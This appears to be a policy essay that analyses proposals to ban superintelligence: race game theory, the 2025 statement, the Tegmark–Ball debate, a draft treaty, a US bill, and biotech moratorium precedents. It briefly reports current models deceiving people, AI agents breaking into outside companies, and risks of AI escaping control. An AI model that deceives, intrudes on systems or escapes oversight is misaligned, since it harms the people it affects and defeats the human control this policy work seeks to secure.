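States behave differently if one has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope. Trump says the United States leads China by at least a year. In this model, a large lead is a reason for the leader to take more care, so his refusal makes sense only if he thinks the danger is small, as he has said outright, or that the lead is fragile, or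 that China would catch up during a pause.

The model also has a generous idea of a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins the prize, and always safely. This is closer to a careful delay than to the ban that the 2025 signers want, which could last forever if scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe. A state that expected to give up the prize for good would have to do a different sum. Roussel and colleagues also leave out the problem of checking whether the other side has really stopped. (Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.)

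Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Two states are close to deploying advanced AI. It costs *I* to build, is worth *V* if it works safely, and has a probability π of being safe. Otherwise both states lose *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
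- Second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state rushes to deploy first when the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs include the same loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, which cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The state deploys once *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

For example, let *I* be 10, π be one half, *D* be 100 and *S* be zero. Each state rushes once the prize is worth more than 20, but deploying is worth the risk only if the prize is worth more than 120. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the second threshold rises to 1,020 while the first stays at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

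This result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy a system that is just as dangerous, so waiting makes nobody safer. If the rival would also hold back, the state would be choosing between deploying and no deployment at all, and it would wait unless the prize was worth at least 120. In the evenly matched example from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins, safely, about 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Because of that reduction, a large enough *C* can give a state reason to stop even if its rival doesn't.

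The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. Tan's assumption is more plausible in the last weeks of a race between equals, while Roussel and colleagues' is more plausible earlier, or when one side is far ahead. Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But a pause that each side could verify would change what each expects the other to do, and the outcome depends on those expectations.

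Fear of a catastrophe can also make a race worse. If a state believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 45% chance, the threshold at which it rushes falls from 20 to 10 in the example above, and it falls further the more the state fears a catastrophe. An American official who takes the danger seriously but trusts China's engineers less than America's could therefore conclude that the United States should go faster.

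Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, although a deposit big enough to cover global ruin is impossible. Alternatively, states could agree in advance to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive at least about 45% of it to remove both states' reason to deploy too early. Verification helps while both states are far from success, but near the end it could show the state that is behind that it is about to lose, and so prompt a rush. Tan would therefore combine verification with sharing the prize.

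Fu's description of AI as a shared asset is at least compatible with such a bargain. After his summit with Xi, Trump rejected the idea of opening up American AI, arguing that a country in the lead does not do that.

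## Making consensus a condition of development

If the United States and China agreed to hold back, they would still need a rule for when anyone could go ahead. The *Statement on Superintelligence* offers one. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that its development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The Future of Life Institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Besides AI researchers, Hardin listed as signers the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the businessman Richard Branson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

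The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 signatories for the statement, but the institute's site for the statement showed only 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The true total is therefore uncertain by almost a factor of two.

### What the thirty words require

The ban covers the development of superintelligence, but nobody can measure whether a system is superintelligent until it exists, and by then someone has broken the ban. An enforceable ban has to prohibit something earlier and easier to observe, such as training runs above a certain size.

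The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient for ending the ban. A government could keep the ban for some other reason even if every scientist and voter were satisfied.

The word "will" sets a demanding condition, because scientists would have to agree on a prediction about people as well as machines. An engineer can establish that an aircraft is able to fly safely, but whether it does so depends partly on the airline that maintains it. Researchers might likewise agree that a method of control works and still doubt that a company racing its rivals would apply it properly. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the sentence but changes "will" to "can", as the text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* shows. Scientists are better equipped to judge whether safe development is possible, but their agreement that it is would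 be less reassuring, because a developer could still be careless.

"Safely" and "controllably" are separate requirements. A machine that obeys every order is controllable, but it would be dangerous in the hands of a dictator. A machine might also be safe without being controllable, if it always acted for our good but refused to be switched off. The signers want both and set no standard for either. In his comment to Hardin, Yoshua Bengio wanted systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through misuse, a test that hardly any technology would pass. Max Tegmark asks only that independent experts find the harms small enough to accept.

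The text also does not specify who decides whether the conditions have been met, so a company could claim consensus based on a favorable survey, and an opponent could deny it by citing one prominent dissenter. The conditions might never be met under Bengio's standard, but they could be under Tegmark's if somebody has the authority to decide.

### Three premises and a debate

The statement contains no argument, but Tegmark supplied most of one in his November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, which Shapira hosted. It has three premises:

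1. If superintelligence goes wrong, nobody will be able to undo the harm.
2. When the possible harm is that great, whoever wants to build the technology should have to show that it is safe.
3. Independent experts can judge whether the builder has shown it.

Tegmark defended the first premise with the history of the car. After many people died in cars, governments introduced seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits. He thinks learning from mistakes is the right approach to most technology, including most AI, but that it fails once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable. This is why governments don't sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets.

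Ball accepted part of this. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, he said, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. But he put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated.

Let *B* be the value of success, *L* the loss from catastrophe, and *p* the chance of catastrophe. Building is worth the risk if (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pL*.

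| Chance of catastrophe | Building pays only if catastrophe is less than |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball) | about 10,000 times as bad as success is good |
| 5% (median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers) | 19 times as bad |
| 90% (Tegmark, without regulation) | one ninth as bad |

The calculation compares building superintelligence now only with never building it. If people could build it safely in 20 years, as Tegmark hopes, building it now would gain only 20 years of benefits, so the case for waiting would be stronger than the table implies.

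Ball also argued that regulation can be hard to undo. His example was the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. It took shape when doctors thought a disease was much the same in every patient, so it looks for average results across large groups. This approach works poorly for personalised treatments, but the people who run clinical trials have a stake in keeping it. Ball's worst fear is a state run by a few people who control advanced AI, and he thinks licensing could make that more likely. These are serious drawbacks, but human extinction would be harder to undo than a badly designed agency.

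The two also disagreed about whether AI could escape its makers' control. Ball observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that none of these loops ran out of control. Tegmark replied that humans had been part of every such loop and had set the pace. His reply looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because Anthropic's chief executive says AI is already speeding up the development of its successors.

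### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe. At the time of the debate, an American company could have released a superintelligent system without anyone's approval, and the people it harmed could have sued afterwards. The statement reverses that default by making consensus a condition of development. Tegmark, who complained that America regulated sandwiches more than superintelligence, considers the reversal ordinary because inspectors already check a restaurant's kitchen before it opens.

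His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. He wrongly said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. Very few were harmed in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because it shows that requiring evidence before approval prevented harm.

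Ball replied that anyone proposing a new regulator has a burden of proof too, because regulatory regimes always have side effects. But when the evidence is unclear, only one side can have the benefit of the doubt. Which side should get it depends on which mistake would be worse and harder to correct, so the second premise rests largely on the first.

Tegmark offered one argument that holds even if extinction is unlikely. He estimates that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on safety and clinical trials because they can't sell a medicine until it passes. A company that must prove its product is safe has a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

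The third premise is the weakest. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They check positive claims about its parts, for instance that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. Tegmark answered that regulators ultimately want to know about the whole machine, such as how many hours it flies between failures. He added that a company must show that a reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. (American regulators use roughly that figure as a safety goal, though it is not quite the legal rule he described.)

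Both calculations rely on knowledge that nobody has about superintelligence. Aircraft engineers understand how metal cracks and have records of millions of flights, but AI researchers don't yet have an accepted safety test for today's models. Experts could therefore have some confidence in rejecting an application to build superintelligence, but they could hardly approve one. That is enough to justify a ban for now, but it leaves no way to lift the ban later.

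### Defining the harm instead of the machine

Ball's main complaint about the statement was that a law would have to define superintelligence, and any definition would cover things people want. He imagined a model that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned about law better than any person. He expected such a model by about 2030 and saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. He feared that in practice legislators would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it sounded too scary.

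Both men can claim some support from events in 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a broad enough ban in 2025 might have prevented that proof. But OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies in July, so models of that generation were not harmless.

Tegmark's licensing proposal avoids the definition by listing outcomes that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Each company would have to show that its system would not cause them. Drug law works the same way, he said. Legislators made companies measure all the side effects rather than ban medicines that cause missing limbs, since the next bad drug might damage the kidneys instead.

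Under Tegmark's approach a regulator would know what to look for, but a law must still specify who has to apply. Ball said that Lumina, a company that released a genetically engineered bacterium meant to prevent cavities, did not have to consult the FDA because the statute classes the product as a probiotic. Tegmark would cover any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which might include a lot of ordinary software.

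Ball also doubted that a regulator with such a wide remit would limit itself to preventing catastrophes. He would not worry if the nine Supreme Court justices voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected them to say no every time. But a panel of union representatives and other interested groups might block the same model because it threatened jobs.

Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government. That would meet much of Ball's objection, but it would leave out what many signers care about. By Tegmark's account, Mullen worried about losing control, which he saw as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders objected to the harm to human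 dignity, and some asked why they should help atheists build a new god.

Ball also objected that a ban would have to exempt somebody. If people can establish safety only by experimenting, a specially approved group would be allowed to run experiments that nobody else could, and it would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Licensing largely avoids this problem because any company could apply.

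### Collingridge's dilemma

The need for an exempt group follows from Ball's claim that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under constraint. This is an extreme case of a problem that the British academic David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

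He still thought people should try to steer technology. Because early predictions are so unreliable, he recommended choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. This seems to favour the signers, since a government can lift an unnecessary ban but can't recall a superintelligence that has escaped.

The signers want to act before the technology is built, but they ask for knowledge that normally comes afterward. If building it is the only way to get that knowledge, the ban blocks the evidence that could lead to lifting it. The signers need another source of evidence, and the obvious one is weaker systems.

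The main disagreement is probably over how much weaker systems can reveal. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, researchers can study it in today's models, learn to prevent it and move to more capable systems in small steps, and they might eventually satisfy the condition. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. In that case, small steps would produce a long record of success before the disaster. Evidence from existing models cannot completely rule this out.

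Ball's preferred sequence has its own timing problem. He wanted society to gain experience with AI, let the courts deal with harms, and turn the lessons into standards over the next decade or more. Tegmark asked whether those standards might come after superintelligence had arrived. Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes," and eight months later he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Has any technology met such conditions?

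Nobody demanded scientific consensus or public support before allowing the car, the computer or the internet, and Tegmark agrees that societies have usually regulated after the harm. His favourite examples, drugs and nuclear reactors, didn't meet this condition either. The FDA can approve a drug over the objections of its outside advisers, and it doesn't poll the public. A company bears the burden of proof before it sells a drug, but the FDA lets it make the drug and test it on volunteers first. Reactor builders do need permission before construction, but scientists had run experimental reactors for years before the licensing rules existed.

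Scher and colleagues cite an international protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology in advance. The protocol forbids countries to use these lasers in war or transfer them to anyone, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't try to prevent testing. The closest precedent for requiring consensus first is probably heritable genome editing, where scientists asked for broad societal consensus before anyone went ahead.

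The objection is right that requiring consensus before development would have blocked the car, which makes it a bad test for technology in general. But the signers propose it for only one technology, because they think the harm would be irreversible. Anyone who agrees with them about that can accept the objection and still support the ban.

Past safety regulation is an argument against requiring consensus, though, because governments that required proof of safety appointed somebody to apply a standard rather than waiting for a profession to agree. The statement's organisers have since moved toward this approach. In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI both before development and before release. He also asked for criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.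 His proposal would make companies "guarantee" that their systems were controllable and safe, which is more than Tegmark had asked for and more than any aircraft manufacturer could promise.

### A draft treaty and a bill

Two groups have written detailed proposals for a prohibition. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that cites the 2025 statement. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026.

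| | 2025 statement | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Developing superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, training above a set size, and some AI research | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and AI with certain "precursor" abilities |
| When the ban ends | Not before consensus and buy-in | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly in decades | Never, though a separate pause on advanced AI ends once rules exist |
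| Who decides | Nobody named | The United States and China, each with a veto | A new federal department approves advanced AI; Congress would have to repeal the ban |

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

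Most of the limits concern computing power. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

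An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, which can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, would need two years at full speed to reach the prohibited level. That is slow enough to make cheating unattractive. But the cluster would pass 10^22 operations in little more than a week, so smaller violations would be hard to prevent.

The limits would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without reporting it to anyone. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient, though its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

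Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, there is an established consensus that their methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. The governing council, initially the United States and China, decides only by consensus, so either country could presumably keep the ban in place forever. The monitored project looks much like the exempt body that Ball fears. They reply that on the present path a private company would probably build superintelligence, and that between one and ten people would control it.

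Sanders and Casar drop the statement's conditions. Their ban is permanent, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment.

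The sponsors have had the trouble with definitions that Ball predicted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which existing models arguably already do. The definition in the bill they later introduced required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

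The "precursor" abilities are a bigger problem. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include the capacity to deceive humans, and researchers have already seen today's models deceive people. Read literally, the bill could ban products that companies now sell, although Casar says it would not pause all AI. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

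The bill was still in committee in the autumn, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Who might drop out

Signing the 2025 statement did not mean endorsing either of these texts, and the signers' published comments give only hints about who would refuse. Some who signed out of concern for national security would probably reject the treaty, because its drafters admit that it gives up America's lead in AI, and it would let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs. Some computer scientists would object to the limits on research.

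A permanent ban would lose different signers. Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and Stuart Russell denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense. But Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, so he might well prefer a permanent ban to one that scientists could end. Conservatives such as the broadcaster Glenn Beck might object to a new federal department. Sympathetic groups outside the list of signers have also hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

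A detailed statement can still attract support. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has 34 principles, including criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, and Bannon, Beck, Bengio and Russell endorsed it, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. But these are still principles, and it is much easier to agree that executives should answer for serious harm than to accept a 20-year sentence or a foreign inspector.

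Politicians can also cite signers in support of details the signers never saw. In March 2026 a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement and named Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among those behind the statement. The bill proposed a moratorium on building AI data centers, which the statement does not mention.

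## When scientists agreed to wait: recombinant DNA, genome editing and mirror life

Since 1974, biologists have agreed several times to hold off on work they considered too dangerous. Their agreements are the closest precedents for what the 2025 signers want from AI developers, though none was based on a brief statement. Specialists wrote the texts mainly for other specialists, and most were hundreds of words long or more.

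| Case | Text | Who signed | What already existed | Who could break ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Letter of about 800 words | 11 scientists, several of whom did such experiments | The method, and bacteria with new resistance genes | Any good molecular biology laboratory |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Short letter | 39 influenza researchers | The altered viruses | A few specialised laboratories |
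| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Statement of about 900 words, with the main conditions in one sentence of 50 | 12 organisers of a summit | Editing tools in wide use | Anyone with embryos, the tools and some skill |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Journal article and a separate technical report | 38 scientists | Some mirror-image molecules, but no organism | Nobody yet |

### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the joined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA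 Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

This didn't stop other scientists. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, to give *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids, and some were planning the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked."

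In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), proposing that scientists throughout the world voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gives bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joins DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

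The scientists who signed the 1974 letter admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Several were giving up work of their own. Some of the experiments the letter cited as examples of the new method came from the laboratories of Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, who all signed it. By contrast, the company heads who signed the 2023 sentence about extinction did not promise to give up anything. Many scientists protested the 1974 letter, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them observed the halt.

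About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to end it. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with safeguards. In their report, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

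| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
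| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

They still wanted to put off a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or copying toxin genes. They called their ratings interim and expected later evidence to raise or lower them. They planned for protection to be strictest at the start.

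Participants didn't need to agree on how dangerous the work was, and Berg and colleagues acknowledged that their assessments might differ. Scientists restarted the work without first agreeing that it was safe. They could do so because the meeting supported the idea of building weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

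NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria of which, on average, no more than one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre could still leave about 10,000 survivors, which is one reason to require physical barriers as well. EK3 also required researchers to test the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals.

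Members of Congress and state and local politicians proposed laws to control the research, but according to the National Library of Medicine none passed. NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing funding, but it had no such power over private companies. The guidelines allowed for amendments, and NIH relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

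The moratorium delayed the riskiest experiments by less than two years, and Berg thought the early caution may have contributed to the technology's eventual success. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the history magazine Distillations. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction might cite it as a false alarm raised by eminent scientists, but nobody could have known the danger was small without studying it.

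### Whom the scientists left out

The scientists at Asilomar reached agreement in four days partly because they discussed so little. The organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, according to *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* co-written by the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut. They did invite lawyers to help with legal and ethical questions, along with 16 journalists. But the participants, most of them American and none from the developing world, said almost nothing about what genetic engineering would mean for farmers, patents or food. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

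*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that this sort of self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a while but ultimately makes people distrust them. Events soon after Asilomar support this argument. By 1977 activists and some scientists wanted to ban the research, and Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". *CRISPR Democracy* also treats the later fights over genetically modified crops as reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded. That is harder to establish, since people also objected to those crops because they distrusted the companies that sold them, and a broader agenda in 1975 might not have changed their minds.

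Research could still go ahead after the public was consulted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard, asked for a halt to the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents to study it. The panel recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions, and the council agreed. This is one of the best early examples of informed public support, though the panel represented only one city. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits the hearing with helping to shape the modern biotechnology industry.

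In 2025 the historian Luis Campos organised an anniversary summit at Asilomar with a wider range of people. Participants drafted several statements, which they called "entreaties", and the organisers would publish only those with at least 30 named supporters, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. North Carolina State University reported that the outcome "was not consensus". The broader mix of participants probably made agreement harder to reach, much as a longer statement tends to lose signatures.

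### Heritable genome editing

Forty years after Asilomar, Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, helped to write a statement that gave the public a much larger role. By then, researchers could edit DNA cheaply and accurately with a tool called CRISPR. Changes to a patient's blood cells end with that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo, egg or sperm can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington on whether anyone should make changes that can be inherited.

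The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), a statement by the summit's 12 organisers, set two main conditions for using heritable editing in patients. These closely resemble the two conditions that the AI signers set ten years later.

| | Genome editing, 2015 | Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Clinical use, including trials | Development |
| Scientific condition | Safety and efficacy issues "have been resolved" | "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably |
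| Public condition | "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use is appropriate | "strong public buy-in" |
| What may continue | Laboratory research, as long as no edited embryo starts a pregnancy | Not specified |
| Review | "on a regular basis" | Not specified |
| Force | Going ahead would be "irresponsible" | A prohibition |

The 2015 organisers required society to agree on each proposed use rather than on the technology as a whole, so people could accept editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and still reject editing for height. The AI signers ask for a single decision on superintelligence, which would have a very large number of uses. The 2015 text also has a clear boundary, because scientists can study edited embryos in a dish without starting a pregnancy, but nobody has found an equivalent boundary for superintelligence.

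Neither text names anyone who could decide when the public has agreed. The genome editors' experience suggests that such a condition can weaken. In 2017 the US academies recommended permitting trials for severe inherited disorders under strict regulation, and in 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances. Both reports were among those that called for "extensive and inclusive public participation", according to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*. Participation is a much weaker requirement than consensus, because a government can hold a public debate and then go ahead over the public's objections. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from "impermissible as long as" the risks were unknown to "permissible if" researchers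 determined them accurately.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers called his work irresponsible and criticised his secrecy, study design and medical reasons. But they also wrote that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. They no longer asked for broad societal consensus but for "attention to societal effects", and they expected public acceptance to vary from country to country.

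Only five of the original 12 organisers served on the second committee, so the change may be due as much to new members as to people changing their minds. The geneticist Eric Lander, one of the members who had left, favoured a stricter approach. In March 2019 he and colleagues from seven countries called for a temporary worldwide moratorium on making genetically modified children. Countries would voluntarily commit to approving heritable editing only if certain conditions were met. NIH supported the moratorium, but the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, doubted that it was the best way to proceed.

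BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes Sarah Norcross, director of the charity that publishes BioNews, who argued that a moratorium would not have deterred He because he had acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. She is probably right about him, but a ban can also stop clinics, investors and hospital committees that would rather stay within the rules. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, which probably did more to discourage imitators than any statement could.

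### An approaching test of the two conditions

The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Since then researchers have come closer to meeting the safety condition. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies of base editing, a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia University both found that it reduced large chromosome errors in embryos. But in some embryos the edit did not reach every cell, and both teams found unintended changes to other genes.

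The ethicist Laurie Zoloth pointed out that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without a pregnancy and a child, a difficulty that may outlast these problems. Dean Ball made much the same point about superintelligence, but embryo researchers can at least study animals first. In November 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for safety data from several generations of primates, which would take many years, and warned that results in primates might still not carry over to humans (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)).

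The same organisations had asked for a ten-year moratorium that May. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposed stronger legal bans and denying funding, academic credit and equipment to anyone who violated the moratorium. The organisations' members develop treatments whose genetic changes do not pass to children, and they feared that a scandal over edited babies would turn the public against all genetic medicine. So part of the industry had a commercial reason to oppose heritable editing. In AI, the companies with the most to lose from a scandal are also the ones trying to build superintelligence.

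Several start-ups want to edit embryos anyway. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. A co-founder, Cathy Tie, then started another, Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on donated embryos in New York. Tie hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo, who helped write the 2018 summit statement, said in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest.

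South Africa was late to consult the public. Its health research ethics council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates asked for wider discussion. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national dialogue began in October 2026. The dialogue may give South Africans a say, but it cannot establish the worldwide agreement that the 2015 text seems to call for.

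The record so far is somewhat encouraging for the AI signers, because the restraint they want has largely held in genome editing for 11 years, with one notorious exception. However, laws in about 70 countries have supported that restraint, and the technique was too crude to be safe for most of that time. If editing becomes safe, governments will have to decide whether to still require the public's agreement before allowing it.

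### Pausing after the virus exists

Influenza researchers stopped at a later stage, after the experiment was done. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. The following January, 39 researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) cites only one earlier American suspension of biomedical research, the one on recombinant DNA.

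The signers had already done the experiments that alarmed people. They wanted time to "clearly explain the benefits" of the research and how they limited its risks, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The Independent reported that they also maintained their laboratories were safe. The 1974 signers, by comparison, had admitted that they did not know how dangerous their work was.

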